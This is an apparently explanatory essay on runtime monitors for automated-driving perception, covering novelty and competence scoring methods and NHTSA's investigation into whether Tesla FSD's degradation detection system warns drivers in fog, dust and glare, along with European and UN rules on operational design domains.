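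Software searches the graph for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection, entering a roundabout or having a vehicle ahead. It then counts how often the same combination of patterns occurs in the training data and calculates

coverage = min(n, c) / n

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Here c is the count and n is the number of examples considered sufficient. Complexity is a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the variety of elements in the scene, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of traffic. If n is 2,000, a combination with 500 examples has a coverage of 0.25. If its complexity is 0.4, its competence is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. With 2,000 or more examples, its competence would be 0.6.

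Braat and colleagues trained a planner on data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. Higher competence scores went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only between −0.087 and −0.103, so the score explained about 1% of the variation in error. That relationship is too weak for a vehicle to use in deciding when to stop. The score is more useful to a data team, which can see from the counts that roundabouts, for example, are rare in both cities.

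The nine patterns describe single moments and don't include traffic lights. They also don't include which side of the road traffic drives on, so a Boston intersection can count as familiar even though traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. About 3% of the Singapore scenes and 2% of the Boston scenes matched no pattern, including one that appears to be in a car park.

Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, in *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, use a catalogue of formal descriptions instead of counts. A situation is novel if it matches no entry. In their example, a test car on a simulated two-lane highway starts with an empty catalogue, so every situation is novel. Experts review the recordings and add three entries: the car is in the left lane, the car is in the right lane with no other car present, and another car is at least 50 m behind in the left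 lane. The test car then records only situations that match none of these.

The catalogue can reveal an unusual arrangement of ordinary vehicles that image statistics would miss. But a match means only that experts decided they had enough data of that kind. The method also examines one moment at a time, so it cannot recognise an unusual sequence of familiar moments.

Braat's graph and Saxena's catalogue both rely on a processed list of objects. In operation, perception would produce that list, so a perception error could go undetected. For example, if perception misses a car, the situation may match "no other car around" and count as known.

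Two examples, a blurred lens and a horse on a straight highway in clear weather, show how the methods differ. No study has tested the methods together, so the table gives the results expected from their designs.

| Method | Horse on the highway | Blurred lens |
|---|---|---|
| Domain monitor | No alarm, unless the ODD excludes animals and the vehicle can recognise them | No alarm, unless the ODD limits blur |
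| Averages over the whole image | Probably no alarm if the horse is small in the picture | Alarm |
| PROWL | Probably flags the horse if it isn't on the list | Uncertain; familiar objects may also look unknown |
| Feature distance | Depends on how far the horse shifts the features | Probably a larger distance, as with simulated noise |
| Road graph | No alarm; straight roads are common in the data | No alarm while perception still supplies a plausible list of objects |
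| Situation catalogue | Alarm only if perception reports the horse and no entry matches | May count the road as empty if perception misses the cars |

### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

Perception can be correct even when an input triggers an alarm for being unfamiliar. A detector that was never trained on a car with a Christmas tree on its roof may still place such a car in the right lane at the right distance, which is all the planner needs. Braat and colleagues show a similar case for planning, a Boston scene with low competence in which the planner correctly predicted that the vehicle would stay stopped behind the one in front.

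In the chain of inclusions, out-of-distribution detection checks coverage at runtime. It doesn't measure adequacy, so it can flag inputs that perception handles well and miss failures on inputs that closely resemble the network's training data.

The right response therefore depends on the consequences of a false alarm. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* suggests switching to a second network with different training data or a different sensor, or ending the trip as soon as possible. If the second system can handle the input, switching is usually the better first step because most alarms may be false, as with domain exits. In Saxena and colleagues' work, detecting a novel situation only starts a recording. A modern vehicle's sensors produce about 5 GB of data per second, so a ten-second false alarm takes up about 50 GB of storage but doesn't change how the car drives.

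## Tesla's low-visibility investigation: a deployed monitor in question

The monitors in the previous section ran on test vehicles or on recorded data. Tesla began putting a monitor in its customers' cars in 2021, when it started to phase out radar. Its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed, relying only on cameras to see the road. A separate function, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver.

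Tesla describes FSD (Supervised) as a Level 2 system in its correspondence with NHTSA. On SAE International's scale, Level 2 means that the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises the whole time. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that Tesla requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary. The driver therefore remains responsible in both fog and clear weather.

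A domain monitor with the entry "no fog" would check for fog. Tesla's system has the more ambitious task of judging whether perception is adequate, whatever the cause. In principle this is the better check for a camera, because FSD may work well in thin fog but fail to detect a car in low sun on a clear day. But the software can only infer adequacy from other signs, and it can be wrong.

### From four crashes to nine

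NHTSA opened its first-stage investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. Causes of the poor visibility included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

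On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the stage it must complete before it can seek a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the new investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and the agency will also examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

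The agency had meanwhile changed its description of the problem. In 2024, it was investigating whether FSD's "engineering controls" reacted appropriately to poor visibility. In 2026, the alleged defect was that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Cameras are known to be unable to see through dust, and a supervised system can work within that limitation if the driver learns of it in time. The investigation now focuses on whether the driver receives that warning.

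In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again did not detect the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

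The agency hasn't published how many crashes had no alert and how many had a late one. A monitor that never reacts to dust probably needs better training data or another sensor. One that reacts half a second before impact may need only a lower threshold, unless visibility dropped suddenly just before the crash, as it can when a car comes over a hill into low sun.

#### An update that might have affected three

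The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed the required report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis almost two years later, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim for a remedy, because "affected" could mean an alert early enough to prevent the crash, or one that came slightly sooner and changed nothing. The update would apparently have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA's concern accordingly extends to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

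The count of nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. How Tesla searched its records is not public. One obvious method, looking for crashes that followed a visibility alert, would miss every crash in which the monitor failed completely. NHTSA's later definition of a relevant crash avoids this problem because it includes poor visibility that the vehicle detected, that someone identified afterwards, or that a customer alleged.

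Calculating a crash rate would also require mileage data. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode from July 2024 onward, which excludes the period of the fatal crash. Total mileage would understate the crash rate in poor visibility. If FSD drives 2% of its miles in fog, dust or glare, its crash rate in those conditions is 50 times the rate calculated by dividing the same crashes by all its miles. To count the miles driven in those conditions, Tesla would need a reliable record of poor visibility, which it can't get from a monitor that fails to detect it.

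### What a checkable domain would need

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, comes close to specifying a checkable ODD. It defines reduced visibility by its effect, as circumstances the vehicle "cannot clear", such as airborne particles or light sources, that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlights. Fog of the same density could meet the definition for one car but not for another with different cameras.

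The central requests concern what the system can recognise, how far it can see and how quickly it reacts.

| What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide | What the answer would establish |
|---|---|
| Conditions that may reduce FSD's ability to detect and project a path | Where perception may be inadequate |
| Conditions the system recognises and keeps driving in | Which impairments Tesla considers tolerable |
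| Conditions the system recognises and disengages in, with the severity that makes the difference | Where the domain ends |
| Conditions the system cannot recognise | Which exits only the driver can notice |
| Maximum distances for detecting and for classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the accuracy of relative speed | How fast the car can drive and still stop |
| Time from the first view of the obscurity to recognition, then to the decision, the alert and disengagement | Whether the driver has time to act |

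Few published ODDs contain anything like the fourth row. Waymo's statement, for instance, includes all fog but omits what its vehicles fail to recognise. Tesla can also fill in this row less completely than the others, since engineers can list only the blind spots they have found.

The distances would let a planner turn visibility into a speed limit. Suppose FSD detects a stopped car at 150 m in clear air but at only 50 m in a certain fog. At the braking rate of 4.6 m/s² used earlier, and ignoring delays, the highest speed from which it can stop is

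√(2 × 4.6 × 150) ≈ 37 m/s, or 134 km/h, in clear air

√(2 × 4.6 × 50) ≈ 21 m/s, or 77 km/h, in fog

"Fog" alone is too coarse for this calculation, and NHTSA asks for measures of severity such as visibility range where Tesla has them.

The time intervals matter because a human has to act on the warning. Suppose a car at 100 km/h is 150 m from a stopped vehicle when the dust that hides it comes into view. Braking takes 84 m, which leaves 66 m, or 2.4 seconds, before the driver must brake. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the system has 0.9 seconds to recognise the dust and issue the alert. A driver who has been looking elsewhere will need longer, and if they need 2.4 seconds or more, the system has no time left.

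#### The monitor's own training data

NHTSA also asks about two pieces of software called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Judging by their names, these are probably an older and a newer version of the monitor. For each, it requests the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust, and ten randomly chosen examples of every condition that triggers the failsafe. It also asks for the thresholds and the counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms.

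If the monitor learned from examples, as these requests imply, its training data must also cover the conditions it will face. A team that adds a learned monitor because it doubts its perception data must therefore justify a second dataset. The monitor's task is simpler, but if dust storms are rare in the first dataset, they will probably be rare in the second, because the same fleet recorded both.

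Another request covers changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. NHTSA wants to know how much these changes increased missed detections. Drivers complain when a car brakes for nothing but usually don't notice a missed warning, so a company that tunes its monitor by customer feedback will tend to make it less sensitive.

Even when the system detects a problem correctly, the driver can still miss the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, so drivers have to look at the screen to notice it. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the changes and provide any tests of their effect on safety. A quieter alert may be sensible if most alerts are false or trivial, but it makes the important ones much less useful.

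#### "All conditions"

The letter also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

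Taken literally, the second statement is an ODD without exclusions, and its reader is the driver. A car owner might mistake it for a guarantee about perception, as a planning engineer might mistake a list of conditions in the earlier cases, but the owner has no test results, interface document or colleague in the perception team to consult. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene.

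### When the monitor fails with the cameras

Tesla has not said publicly which signals its monitor uses. If it relies on the driving cameras, as the names of its two versions suggest, the conditions that prevent the perception system from seeing can also prevent the monitor from working.

Dust is the clearest example of the problem. A pale cloud across the road hides the car inside it, so the perception network finds no car, just as it would on an empty road. The monitor has to detect that this part of the image has less contrast than it should, but pale concrete under a white sky also has little contrast. The rest of the image may be sharp, so averaging contrast over the whole image won't help much.

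Such failures undermine the usual argument for a backup. Suppose perception loses the car ahead in 1% of low-visibility encounters, and the monitor overlooks 10% of all such encounters. If the two failures were independent, they would coincide in

1% × 10% = 0.1%

of encounters. But suppose the monitor overlooks 60% of the encounters in which perception fails, because the same haze defeats both. They then coincide in 0.6%, six times as often. The monitor's overall miss rate can still be 10%, since it may do slightly better on the other 99%. The counts of hits and misses that NHTSA requested would not reveal this unless Tesla also separated them by whether perception had failed at the time.

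A monitor that shares the detector's camera can still be useful, because judging that an image is poor is often easier than finding a car in it. The drone monitor in the previous section used the detector's images and separated every taped-lens image from the clear ones. Direct sun leaves a patch of pixels at maximum brightness, which software can measure without recognising any objects.

The sequence of images also contains useful evidence. A car that FSD has followed for ten seconds doesn't normally vanish from its lane. If the track disappears and neither vehicle has turned off the road, the system could treat this as a sign of failing perception and slow down. This might help in crashes where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, but it can't help where FSD never detected one.

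An independent sensor such as radar would cover more cases, because sun glare doesn't affect radio waves and they pass through fog and dust much better than light does. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that Tesla engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep radar, and quotes private messages in which he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He argued that no such radar existed at the time, and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with ordinary radar, which made the combined signal noisier.

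That argument has some force for perception, because a planner that receives a false radar echo may brake for a bridge. It is weaker for a monitor, which could leave radar out of the estimate of where the cars are and use it only to flag disagreements, such as a strong echo where the cameras show an empty road. A false echo would then cause a warning or a slight reduction in speed. Too many false warnings would annoy drivers into ignoring them, but that is a smaller problem than sudden braking.

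Electrek's headline refers to an internal Tesla file titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave to NHTSA during the first stage of the investigation. NHTSA considers the file relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for the tests and messages behind it. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla here, thinks the file almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but it is guessing from the title because the contents are not public. The file might equally describe a single incident or an argument that Tesla later rejected.

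### Tesla's answer and the state of the case

Tesla's most specific public answer concerns glare. According to NHTSA, the company said on an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras.

NHTSA has requested Tesla's technical description, but the general idea is plausible. A camera normally compresses its sensor's readings into a picture for people. If the sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness and the picture only 256, each group of 16 neighbouring levels becomes one. A grey car at level 4,000 and bright haze at 4,010 would look identical in the picture, but a network that received the raw readings could still tell them apart.

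"Eliminates" is a much stronger claim. If the sun pushes both the car and the haze past the sensor's maximum, both read 4,095 and the raw data doesn't contain the difference either. Better use of the readings also helps little when dust is so thick that almost no light from the car reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked which hardware and software versions have the feature, how much it reduces glare, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

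The rest of Tesla's case is mostly confidential. Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its detailed explanation of how FSD behaves in reduced visibility, arguing that competitors would benefit from it. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version because the confidentiality request covers all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (December 2025) seeks the same protection for data on 22 reported incidents. The public findings are therefore NHTSA's summary of evidence that Tesla supplied, and outsiders can't check either side's reading of it.

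Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those for the crash data, the "Radar Saves Us" material and the changes made to reduce false detections (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The requests about recognisable conditions, detection distances and the monitor's training data kept the August deadline.

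The defect remains an allegation, and NHTSA has not ordered a recall over it. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says an engineering analysis usually takes 18 months, so this one would end around September 2027. The agency can then close the case or press for a recall.

### Legal duties at the edge of the domain

NHTSA is investigating a possible safety defect and has not accused Tesla of breaking a rule about ODDs. Europe does have such rules for vehicles that drive themselves.

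The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD, and the driving system must recognise them, anticipate an exit and respond when a condition no longer holds. These conditions include rain, snow, fog and light level. At the boundary, the vehicle must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing down and stopping in the safest place it can reach. It must also warn any operator on board or at a remote centre, but it can't rely on handing over control to them.

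United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. When the system is about to leave its domain, it prompts the driver to take control and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, it stops the car, ordinarily no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt. In January 2026, a working party approved a draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems. The draft extends the duty to reach a safe state to vehicles with no driver to take over.

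Regulation No. 157 also requires the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the sensors detect, which must be at least 46 m for a system limited to 60 km/h. The system must have a strategy for detecting conditions that shorten this range and compensating for them, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. The manufacturer must supply this information before approval, whereas NHTSA asked Tesla for similar information after nine crashes.

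Driver assistance falls under a separate UN rule, Regulation No. 171, which treats the person at the wheel as the driver throughout. The system must check that the driver is paying attention and escalate its warnings if not. It does not have to give a ten-second handover at the edge of its domain, because the driver is still legally driving. The United States does not apply these UN regulations, but FSD (Supervised) divides responsibility in the same way.

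The division assumes that a supervising driver can tell when to step in. Drivers can see fog, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the cameras have lost the car ahead. A driver who can still see that car may reasonably expect FSD to brake for it.
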